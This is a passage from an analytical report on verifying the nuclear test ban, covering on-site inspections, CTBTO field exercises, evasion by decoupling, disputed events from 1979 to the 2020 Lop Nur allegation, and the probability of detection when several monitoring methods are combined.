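The final report covers what the team did, what it found and how much access it had. Inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations. The inspected state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment, and its comments go to every party along with the report. Governments then judge the findings, as they do with the sensor data. The Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds a violation, the conference of all the parties can suspend some of the violator's rights under the treaty.

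### What the inspectors would look for

An underground explosion leaves a cavity and broken rock, which cause small tremors as they settle. Distant stations would usually miss these aftershocks, but a temporary network of seismometers inside the search area can detect them and show the team where to concentrate its search. Aftershocks become rarer as the rock settles, so the seismometers need to be in place early.

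To find out whether an explosion was nuclear, inspectors can measure gamma rays from the air or on foot and sample soil, water and gas. Besides xenon, they look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. The National Research Council estimates that inspectors who arrived within 150 days of a one-kiloton explosion would probably detect noble gases.

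Argon-37 is particularly useful for a late inspection because its half-life of about 35 days is roughly three times that of xenon-131m, the longest-lived of the four xenon isotopes. After 150 days, about a twentieth of the argon-37 remains, but only around one part in 6,000 of the xenon-131m. The initial amount of argon-37 depends on the calcium in the rock.

Other traces are visible at the surface, such as craters, cracks and equipment the testers left behind. The team can fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total with binoculars and cameras. The inspected state has to agree to any further flights, which could carry infrared cameras, gamma-ray detectors or magnetic sensors.

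Inspectors need slower methods to find buried structures. Magnetic surveys can reveal the steel lining of a borehole, and gravity surveys can reveal an empty cavity because gravity is very slightly weaker above it. Inspectors can also use ground-penetrating radar, measure how well the ground conducts electricity, or send their own vibrations into the rock and record what comes back.

A cavity, a zone of rubble or a borehole lining can last for years after the aftershocks have stopped and the gases have decayed. But this evidence is more ambiguous, since a large chemical explosion can leave a cavity too. Drilling into the cavity could recover radioactive debris and so show that the explosion was nuclear, though the team would need to know the cavity's position to within about 100 metres, compared with a few kilometres for gas sampling.

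The treaty orders the inspection work in a way that suits this pattern of decay. Inspectors may look for aftershocks and gases in the first 25 days but must wait to survey for buried structures. The treaty's stated reason for this order is to begin with the least intrusive methods.

### Managed access

A search area of up to 1,000 square kilometres may contain a missile base or a laboratory unrelated to nuclear testing. Under rules called managed access, the inspected state can protect secrets at such sites during the inspection. It can cover equipment and limit radiation measurements to checking whether the kinds of radiation relevant to a test are present. Inspectors can't ask to search buildings until the second phase, and then they must show that they need to.

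The state can also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, a twentieth of the largest possible search area. Inspectors may set up equipment along the boundary of a restricted site and look at its open ground from there. If they show that they need to go inside, the state must let some of them in for specific tasks, on terms the two sides negotiate.

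Critics worry that a guilty state would use the rules on restricted sites to obstruct the search. The National Research Council responds that these sites could make the inspectors' job easier by showing them the most interesting places to sample. It calculates that inspectors could still work within about a kilometre of the explosion point, close enough for gas sampling, geophysical surveys and slant drilling.

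This addresses the worry about distance better than the worry about obstruction. The inspected state makes the final decision on access, but the treaty forbids it from using that power to hide a violation. If it refuses access, it must try to demonstrate its innocence another way, and the report to the Council must describe the access it gave. A refusal might persuade some governments that the state is guilty, but the inspectors would still lack physical evidence of a test.

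### How far an inspection depends on the sensors

Inspectors rely on the sensors, or on a government's satellites, to know where to look. If a test is too small or too well muffled for anyone to locate, there will be no inspection, so inspections are not fully independent of the sensors.

Once inspectors know where to go, they can collect evidence that the sensors didn't. A xenon station may miss a test because the wind blew the wrong way or too little gas reached it, but neither problem affects a gas sample taken from the soil above the explosion. The two methods can still fail for the same reason. Rock that holds gas tightly makes detection harder for both, though an inspector has a better chance of catching a slow leak.

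The National Research Council concluded that an inspection would be very likely to find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons if the sensors had located the event precisely enough and nobody obstructed the team. Much below that, it expected inspections to be ineffective unless the team had other sources, such as human intelligence. The CTBTO gives the sensors' threshold as about 500 tonnes, so an inspection could help most between those two figures, where the network may locate an explosion but be unable to show that it was nuclear. An inspection might not resolve a dispute over a smaller event, and the 2020 tremors near Lop Nor may have been that small.

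An inspection would add less for a country with its own good intelligence. The National Research Council thought that if the United States had enough evidence to call for an inspection, it would probably already know whether the explosion was nuclear. But it might not be able to show other governments how it knew. Inspectors' findings go to every party. When the CTBTO (2025) announced its latest exercise, its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said an inspection should provide "a clear, shared account for all to see".

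### Kazakhstan and Jordan

The CTBTO has rehearsed whole inspections in three integrated field exercises. The first, in 2008, was at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. According to the National Research Council, this exercise didn't follow the timetable of a real inspection, but the team practised moving heavy equipment and negotiating access with people playing the inspected state. It exposed weaknesses in communications, noble gas sampling and surveys deep underground.

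Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list how far the first two exercises tested each technique and what the CTBTO, where they work, expected to have ready for the third. These are some of the most important:

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Expected for Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | full, 30 stations | full, 50 stations | ready |
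| Gamma-ray measurement | limited | full | ready |
| Xenon measurement | none | full or partial | ready |
| Argon-37 measurement | demonstration only | full or partial | laboratory analysis away from the site |
| Ground-penetrating radar | limited | full | ready |
| Active seismic surveys | none | partial | ready |
| Drilling | none | none | concept only |

The 2008 exercise thus barely touched the noble gases. The second exercise, held in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014, filled much of this gap, although the team relied on support from member states for several techniques. IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the exercise took four years to prepare and involved 150 tonnes of equipment and more than 200 experts. Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary, said it had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion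 from us".

That claim was much too strong. The team never tested drilling, and a rehearsal without a nuclear explosion can show whether a large team can organise a search, keep its samples secure and interpret many kinds of data, but not how often inspectors would find a real explosion.

### Namibia, 2026

Sri Lanka was due to host the third exercise but told the CTBTO in February 2025 that it couldn't. The organisation turned to Namibia, which had offered in 2022, and postponed the exercise to 2026. It had already held a smaller rehearsal in Hungary, with a search area of 382 square kilometres, according to a CTBTO release on the news site Scoop. In late 2025 it also tested seismic and electrical surveys at a cave system in Slovakia. At the end of that year, some of the new equipment was not ready, including a portable system for measuring argon-37, which was still being designed.

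The exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). About 250 people took part. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), that they came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Some played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state or the countries requesting the inspection.

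Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that the teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, close to the treaty's limit and more than twice the area in Hungary. The organisers used physical props and artificial data but no nuclear material. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an area of desert, rock and dry riverbeds that includes the Rössing uranium mine. Some of the soil is naturally rich in uranium, so a high radiation reading there could be natural. Mines also have many harmless shafts and areas of disturbed ground. The same features could confuse inspectors in a real inspection.

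The preparations were much less realistic. The CTBTO sent about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air, nearly a year after announcing the host. A real team would have six days to arrive and three more to start work, which would rule out most sea transport. The CTBTO bought five cargo pods in 2025 to send more of its equipment by air. The recommendations in a paper by four CTBTO research fellows on the first two exercises also included better logistics and data integration. ONN's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* summarises the paper.

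External evaluators observed the exercise, but the CTBTO doesn't appear to have published their findings as of early December 2026. The public therefore doesn't yet know how many of the planted sites the inspectors found, or whether they mistook any of the mines for a test site.

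## When one method is evaded or silent, do the others fill the gap?

International inspectors can't yet visit the site of a suspected test, so other sensors, satellites and governments' own intelligence have to fill any gap in the seismic evidence. The record of how well they do this is short. It consists of North Korea's six tests, all of which it announced, and disputes over a flash of light in 1979, radioactive gas in 2010 and two tremors near Lop Nur in 2020.

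### Weakening the seismic signal

In 1959 Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation proposed weakening the seismic signal of an underground test by exploding the device in a large cavity rather than in close contact with rock. In this method, called decoupling, the hot gas has room to expand and strikes the walls less violently, so weaker waves travel outwards. Two nuclear tests show that it works, but to different degrees. The American Sterling test of 1966, with a yield of 0.38 kilotons, produced a signal about 72 times weaker than normal. The Soviet test at Azgir in 1976, with a yield of 8 to 10 kilotons, produced a signal only 12 to 15 times weaker.

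In mine masking, a state would set off a test alongside a large mining blast and hope that analysts blamed the mine for the tremor.

Both ideas target seismometers and do nothing about radioactive gas or visible preparations.

### Must an evader suppress every signal?

The National Academy of Sciences based its 2002 assessment of evasion on the point that a state testing in secret has to keep all of the signals low enough to avoid detection and identification, or at least stop others from attributing the test to it. The academy therefore asked whether an evasion plan was practical against so many kinds of monitoring, and whether a test under such constraints would still help the state develop weapons.

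The academy concluded that nobody could confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working IMS. This was a judgement about the risk a government would be taking, so a larger test might still escape detection through luck, and a smaller one might still be caught. The academy thought that Russia and China had the best chance of hiding a test because of their long experience of testing, but that small hidden tests would add little to the threat the two countries already posed to the United States. It considered less experienced countries much less likely to succeed. Even if they did, hidden tests wouldn't let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

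Ten years later the National Research Council reviewed these findings and concluded that evaders' prospects had worsened somewhat. Apart from tests too small to detect, it thought only decoupling and mine masking deserved serious discussion, and it found no new technology that would make either easier. Seismologists had become better at monitoring mining regions and knew more about the limits of mine masking. There was little new information about decoupling, and a tester would still not know beforehand how much it would shrink the signal. The Council called this a difficult technical challenge, and the gap between the Sterling and Azgir results shows why the reduction is hard to predict.

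Some experts have taken evasion more seriously. Lawrence Turnbull, a scientist who worked on arms control for US intelligence, judged decoupling credible for many countries. He and the academies disagreed mainly about how hard it would be for a determined government to overcome the practical obstacles. The evidence can't settle this, because a successful evasion would leave no public record.

The argument that an evader must suppress every signal is also weaker for very small tests. A test of a few tons shakes the ground less than a large one, creates less radioactive gas and needs less equipment, so every method becomes less likely to detect it. A low yield therefore acts like a common-cause failure, even though the methods rely on different physics. The National Research Council accepted that without access to the sites, nobody could rule out very low-yield tests at Lop Nur or at Novaya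 Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

Small tests have escaped notice before, including 26 of the 340 now known at Semipalatinsk. Seismic data from closer stations, rather than a different method, later revealed them.

### Governments that caught what others missed

Other methods have sometimes detected nuclear tests when seismology could not. The United States did not expect the first Soviet test, in August 1949, and had no seismic network to detect it. Routine American air sampling over the Pacific revealed the test.

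In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing an underground test in the Kalahari desert. According to the National Academy of Sciences, US intelligence had missed the preparations, and the actions that followed stopped further work at the site. The redundancy that worked here was between governments rather than types of sensor, and it depended on Cold War rivals sharing what they knew.

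Additional seismometers have provided most of the help in explaining suspicious tremors. The academy reports that in the years around 2000, one or two events a year needed special study, often with data from stations outside the IMS. These events, none of them a nuclear test, included two mine collapses in 1995, a small earthquake near Novaya Zemlya in 1997, and the underwater explosions when a Russian submarine was lost in 2000. The extra data helped analysts explain these events, which is a different task from finding a hidden test.

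### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century. According to Floyd, the IMS detected all six tests. Seismometers recorded every one clearly, but radioactive xenon gave much less consistent evidence:

| Date of test | Body-wave magnitude | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | detected in Canada about two weeks later |
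| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | none attributed to the test |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | detected in Japan and Russia about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | inconclusive readings in Japan |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | none attributed to the test |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | traces reported by South Korea |

The other two IMS networks, infrasound and hydroacoustic, contributed less. Two infrasound stations recorded the 2013 test, and stations of both types recorded the much larger 2017 test.

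North Korea's 2006 test shows how the methods can complement one another. Its yield was below a kiloton, and seismic data couldn't prove that an explosion that small was nuclear. A US aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, and the xenon that reached Canada was consistent with a release from North Korea at the time of the test.

North Korea's 2009 test was several times larger than its 2006 test, and more seismic stations recorded it. The CTBTO also had more xenon detectors than in 2006, but it found no radioactive gas that it could attribute to the test, most likely because the gas stayed underground. In theory North Korea could have faked the test with chemical explosives, but it would have needed thousands of tons of them. No other sensor made up for the missing gas, but governments accepted that the test was nuclear because of its size, its location at the known test site and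 North Korea's own announcement.

Xenon from North Korea's 2013 test was detected almost too late to be useful. After eight weeks, less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained. Analysts could still compare it with the longer-lived xenon-131m, and the ratio matched an explosion around the date of the test. Tracing the gas back to North Korea would have been much harder without a seismic event to establish the date and location.

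The xenon network confirmed two of the six tests counting only the clear cases, or three with South Korea's traces. This is roughly in line with the National Research Council's estimate of at least half, though six tests from one site are too few to check that estimate properly.

The explosions also disturbed the ground for years afterwards. Phelan (2026), in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since the tests began, far more than before. Such tremors would help an inspection team find the site of a large test, but analysts must also distinguish them from any new test.

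None of this directly tests the claim about evasion, because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and all six produced strong seismic signals. The record shows that seismometers very reliably detect openly conducted tests of this size and that xenon sometimes confirms them. There is still no confirmed case of radioactive gas revealing a test that a state had hidden from seismometers.

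### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979, a US Vela satellite designed to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash over the remote ocean south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce this pattern because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, then thins enough for the light to shine through again.

However, the readings from the satellite's two light sensors didn't match each other the way they had for earlier nuclear explosions. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1980 that the signal probably didn't come from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and sunlight had reflected off the debris. US aircraft had searched the air for radioactive material and found none.

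Scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, partly because they had traced sounds recorded by hydrophones to the same part of the ocean. Researchers also found traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, and in 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that the iodine and the underwater sounds together pointed to a nuclear test. Ruina's panel had seen much of this evidence and found it too ambiguous. Many people have suspected Israel, with or without South Africa's help, but neither country has admitted to a test.

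Several methods therefore offered some evidence, but the dispute has lasted for more than 40 years. Each additional clue was weak, and investigators had to look for most of them after the satellite alert. The same explosion would be much more likely to be detected now, because the IMS, which did not exist in 1979, has radionuclide and infrasound stations well suited to detecting atmospheric tests. These stations would help less in identifying who was responsible for a test over the open ocean.

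### The radioactive gas of 2010

In 2012 De Geer, who had worked at Sweden's defence research agency, argued that North Korea had carried out one or two very small tests in the spring of 2010. His evidence was radioactive xenon, barium and lanthanum that stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia had measured that May. Nobody had reported a matching seismic event. If De Geer was right, this would be the missing example of radionuclides revealing a test that seismometers did not detect.

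Seismologists David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards then checked De Geer's claim against recordings from near the test site. They found no explosion at the times he proposed, so any test must have been extremely small. Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen later found a tiny tremor on 12 May 2010 and identified it as a nuclear test. Kim, Richards and colleagues examined that tremor with data from stations in China and concluded that its waves looked like those of an earthquake. Other critics suggested that the radioactive material came from a reactor or another nuclear facility, but De Geer thought the mix of isotopes pointed to a sudden explosion rather than a slow release.

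Most experts don't count the 2010 event as a test, and the seismic evidence gives them good reason. Checking one method against another in this way reduces false alarms, but it can also undermine redundancy. If analysts dismiss radioactive gas whenever no suitable tremor accompanies it, the xenon network can't reveal a test that seismometers have missed. Civilian xenon releases make it difficult for the network to raise a credible alarm without seismic confirmation.

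### The US allegation about Lop Nur

US officials had voiced suspicions about Lop Nur for several years before they accused China of a specific test. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the State Department reported in August 2019 that China had probably carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018, but the report did not find a violation. The department's 2020 report noted that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from Chinese seismic sensors, according to the Polish research institute PISM (2026).

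On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals expired, US Under Secretary of State DiNanno directly accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), that China had also been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He gave no yield or evidence for the 2020 test. He made the accusation while explaining President Trump's instruction to resume US testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

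Floyd replied the same day that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analysis hadn't changed this finding. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the American arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis also found no sign of an explosion near the site in public seismic data for that day. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation completely groundless and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

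Six days later the US government published some details. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that IMS station PS23 in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying that the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". He also ruled out mining blasts and described the event as a single explosion. But he wouldn't give its yield or say whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic data, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026).

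### Two statements from Vienna

On the day of Yeaw's speech, the CTBTO said in its second statement that the IMS had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18. It gave coordinates for both. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both locations more than 100 kilometres from the former test site.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first reported no suspicious event and then announced two events of unknown cause. He suggests that the organisation may have been in contact with US officials. But the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Floyd first said that nothing *consistent with a nuclear test* had appeared, and then that something had appeared but was too small for its cause to be identified. He also began the second statement by referring to "the specific time of 9:18am UTC",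 which Yeaw made public that day. Analysts who know the exact minute can find a faint signal that routine processing would leave out, because the data centre normally needs several stations to locate an event.

Even so, the first statement misled people who took it to mean that the sensors had recorded nothing. For a small event, "we found no sign of a test" and "we can't tell what this was" can both accurately describe the same data.

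The coordinates of the two tremors are also about 59 kilometres apart, which makes it harder to treat them as parts of one explosion. They could still have a common source, because a location based on such weak signals can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres. For the same reason, the distance from the test site doesn't rule out a Chinese test.

### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently and published its findings on 19 February. The P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they often are in explosions. But small earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR couldn't locate the event precisely. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the US claim. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel he saw no "really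 strong conclusive evidence" and that the event could still have been natural.

Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated its size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, if it was an explosion. This fits the National Research Council's conversion formulas, which give about 5 to 20 tons for magnitude 2.75 in the Lop Nur region. Both estimates assume the explosive was in close contact with the rock. If China used decoupling, as the United States alleges, the seismic signal alone can't show how large the explosion was.

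By 23 February the US position sounded slightly more cautious. Yeaw had said on the 17th that there was very little possibility that the event was anything except an explosion. Six days later in Geneva, he called it "a probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's ambassador, Jian Shen, again rejected the accusation and said that China had never violated the test-ban treaty.

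Satellite images didn't help either side. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes and called the result inconclusive. Lop Nur is large, so China could have tested in another part of it, or in the same tunnels without leaving visible marks.

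A search of public earthquake catalogues also found nothing at the site that day. The catalogues do list a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 pm local time (10:38 GMT), but that was 80 minutes after the alleged test, so it was a separate event.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the IMS recordings for smaller events with a more sensitive method called waveform cross-correlation. Software compares new recordings with those of an earlier event, called a template. Two events in nearly the same place produce waves of nearly the same shape, so a match can reveal a signal too weak for ordinary software to notice. Kitov used 76 earlier events as templates and searched three days of data, from 21 to 23 June, because news reports didn't make clear when the alleged test took place.

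The search found 30 possible events in an area roughly 750 kilometres across. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin contained only one for the same period, the 10:38 earthquake. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which led Kitov to suspect that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had checked them, and the paper doesn't link any of them to the US allegation. It does show that small tremors are common in this part of China, so a magnitude 2.75 event there isn't suspicious in itself. The US case depends on the shape of the signal and on how close the event was to the test site, and the public evidence on both is weak.

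*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German foreign policy institute SWP, takes the allegation more seriously. It calls the evidence inconclusive but says that the double signal matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. It says the second signal could have come from a cavity collapsing after a decoupled explosion. It also argues that, if the explosion was decoupled, its yield would have been too large for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives.

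This argument has weak points. SWP describes two explosions beneath the test site, while Yeaw spoke of one explosion and the CTBTO placed both events far from the site. A collapsing cavity should be in the same place as the explosion before it, so SWP's explanation works only if the CTBTO's locations are wrong by a large distance. They may be, but then the data are also too poor to show that the events took place at Lop Nur. The argument about yield also depends on there having been a cavity, and the second tremor is the only public evidence of one.

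SWP is also suspicious because China has offered no convincing explanation and has ignored calls for more openness. That is reasonable, but China might keep its weapons work secret even if it had complied with the treaty.

US suspicions go beyond this one event. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a 9 March Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very low-yield tests at Lop Nur in recent years. That belief may rest on unpublished intelligence.

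### What could other methods have added?

Even proof of an explosion wouldn't show that China had broken the treaty. The treaty allows countries to set off chemical explosives underground and to carry out subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has done 34 of these experiments in Nevada since 1992, according to SWP. A seismometer can't distinguish them from a very small nuclear test, so some other method would have to show that a self-sustaining chain reaction took place.

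Radioactive gas is the most obvious evidence that could fill the gap. Osugi points out that nobody has announced a detection of radionuclides from June 2020. Detecting gas at the right time and place would have greatly strengthened the US case. The lack of a detection supports China's case much less, since a small underground test might release no gas that a distant station could detect. Analysts can still study the stations' measurements from that summer, but they can no longer collect new gas samples. The accusation came more than five and a half years after the alleged test. By then, argon-37, the longest-lasting of the gases that inspectors look for, would have gone through almost 60 half-lives and disappeared.

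The other two IMS networks had little to offer for a small buried explosion so far inland.

More seismometers near the site would probably have helped most. Recording the same event from several directions would locate it more accurately and make it easier to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own site in Nevada. Template matching is another possibility. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who wrote that it may let the IMS detect explosions of a few tons or even less at known test sites. But the method works best when a new event is close to an old one, and nobody is sure where the 2020 events took place.

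On 27 February 2022, seismometers recorded a larger event, a magnitude 4.8 tremor close to Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, had good recordings from Central Asia and Alaska and found that the waves resembled earlier local earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. The seismic data were good enough that no other method was needed.

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation soon after the event. It could also have requested an inspection, but choosing where to send inspectors would have been difficult. The CTBTO's two locations are too far apart to fit inside one inspection area, and both are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The event may also have been too small for inspectors to find evidence without other information, though a US government with good intelligence might have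 been able to supply it.

Osugi suggests that advance notice of large chemical explosions could also have prevented the suspicion. That seems unlikely, because the treaty's voluntary notices cover blasts of 300 tonnes or more and this event appears to have been much smaller.

For the 2020 event, that leaves intelligence as the most promising source. Intercepted messages or a human source could show what happened even if every physical sensor recorded nothing useful. SWP accepts that the United States has understandable reasons for keeping such material secret, but secrecy also prevents China from responding to it in detail.

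Some proposals would make the next dispute easier to resolve. The Arms Control Association's Daryl Kimball wants the United States to begin technical talks with China and Russia on voluntary measures to detect and deter very low-yield tests. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the three countries visit one another's test sites. According to SWP, the Biden administration had already invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

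Working by itself, the United States also set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 in an experiment meant to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

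## How much protection does independence give, in numbers?

The chance that at least one of several methods will detect a violation is easy to calculate from each method's own chance, assuming the methods fail independently. Engineers have tested that assumption much more thoroughly in software and nuclear reactors than anyone has in treaty verification.

### The chance that every method misses

If a method detects a violation with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their separate chances of missing:

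P(all miss) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one method detects the violation is 1 minus this product.

Suppose three independent methods have hypothetical detection chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. All three miss a violation with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.035, so together they detect 96.5% of violations, only 6.5 percentage points more than the strongest method alone. If the violator defeats the strongest method, the other two both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so they still detect 65% of violations.

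Every p in the formula must refer to the same violation. A method that can't detect that violation has a p of zero and adds nothing, so four networks provide at most two good chances of detecting an underground test.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built a computer model of the test-ban network. *CTBT Integrated Verification System Evaluation Model Supplement* (Edenburn, Bunting and colleagues, 2000) uses the formula above to estimate the chance that at least one of the seismic, infrasound, radionuclide and hydroacoustic networks identifies a nuclear explosion as an explosion. It multiplies probabilities across the networks "since the subsystems operate independently". For the chance of showing that the explosion was *nuclear*, it uses the radionuclide network's figure alone, because no other network can show this. An earlier Sandia study with the same model, *Synergy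 among international monitoring system technologies*, found that the combined system did better because its technologies covered different locations, which is a gain in coverage rather than redundancy.

### How many alarms should it take?

The 96.5% figure assumes that an alarm from any one method is enough. Suppose each method also raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, again independently. Acting on any single alarm then gives a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Waiting for two of the three methods to agree cuts this to about 0.03% but lowers detection:

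| | Any one alarm | Two of three alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3% | 0.03% |
| Detection with all three methods working | 96.5% | 60% |
| Detection with the strongest method defeated | 65% | 15% |

If analysts examined 1,000 harmless events a year, they would have about 30 false alarms a year under the looser rule and about one every three years under the stricter one. But if a violator defeated the strongest method, analysts using the stricter rule would detect the violation only 15% of the time, because both of the other methods would have to succeed.

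The 0.03% may also be too low. A quarry blast shakes the ground and produces infrasound, so two methods can raise the same false alarm.

Governments don't have to use one rule for everything. They could investigate after a single alarm and make an accusation only after two.

The detection rule also matters within a network. In an illustrative case from Edenburn and colleagues, a detection requires responses from at least three seismic stations or at least two infrasound stations. By their figures, the seismic stations have a 31.5% chance of meeting their requirement and the infrasound stations 87.6%, so the chance that at least one group does is 91.5%. Also counting responses from two seismic stations and one infrasound station as a detection would raise the total to about 97%, presumably with more false alarms.

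### When one cause disables several methods

If a single cause has a 5% chance of disabling all three methods in the invented example, detection falls from 96.5% to 0.95 × 96.5%, or about 91.7%. Adding a fourth method with a detection chance of 0.9 would raise this to 94.7%, but no number of added methods could raise it above 95% if the same cause disables them too. Reducing the chance of that cause from 5% to 1% would help more, raising detection to 95.5% with only the original three methods.

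For the test-ban network, the common cause might be a fault in the shared communications system. For AI verification, it might be a developer who supplies the evidence for every check.

The psychologist James Reason's well-known "Swiss cheese" model represents layered safeguards as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. Critics object that the model leaves out what the holes are and why they line up. One bad decision can also open a hole in several slices at once, but the model is easy to read as showing separate slices with holes in random places.

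Nuclear engineers try to measure how often backup components fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the US nuclear regulator's method. Analysts take all recorded failures in groups of identical backup components and calculate what share disabled two components together, three together, and so on. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.07% of failures disabled two pumps together. The share is higher for failures caused by the pumps' surroundings (3.5%), human error (1.9%) or design (1.5%).

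Even a 1% share can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. Both would fail about once in a million attempts if their failures were independent, but about 21 times in a million with a 1.07% share.

Reactor operators have decades of failure records, but new data are becoming scarcer. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it makes the shares harder to estimate.

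Treaty verification has no comparable record. Even if North Korea's six announced tests were a fair sample of hidden tests, detecting all six would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of detecting a hidden test is above about 61%.

### Why averages mislead against a violator

Unlike a failing pump, a government planning a violation may look for the conditions in which backup detection methods are weakest. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) therefore treats verification as a game between an inspector and a party that plans any violation strategically.

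Suppose a system would detect 95% of violations at each of four sites but only 20% at a fifth. The average is 80%, but a violator who knows the rate at each site will use the fifth if it suits the purpose, and will then face a 20% chance of detection. A violator can also choose which detection method to defeat. In the invented example, defeating the weakest method leaves detection at 95%, while defeating the strongest leaves it at 65%. The violator will weigh these results against the cost and risk of defeating each method.

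The average is a good guide only if violators don't know where the weak points are or can't exploit them. Secrecy about national technical means may help hide the weak points, though it makes accusations harder to prove.

Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) includes a model of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. The model predicted that fines would cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors were collecting only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. He also describes an arms control result that inspectors should make the most effort where violations would be most profitable, but that violations will concentrate there too.

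### Do separately built safeguards fail separately?

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This approach, called N-version programming, depends on the teams making different mistakes.

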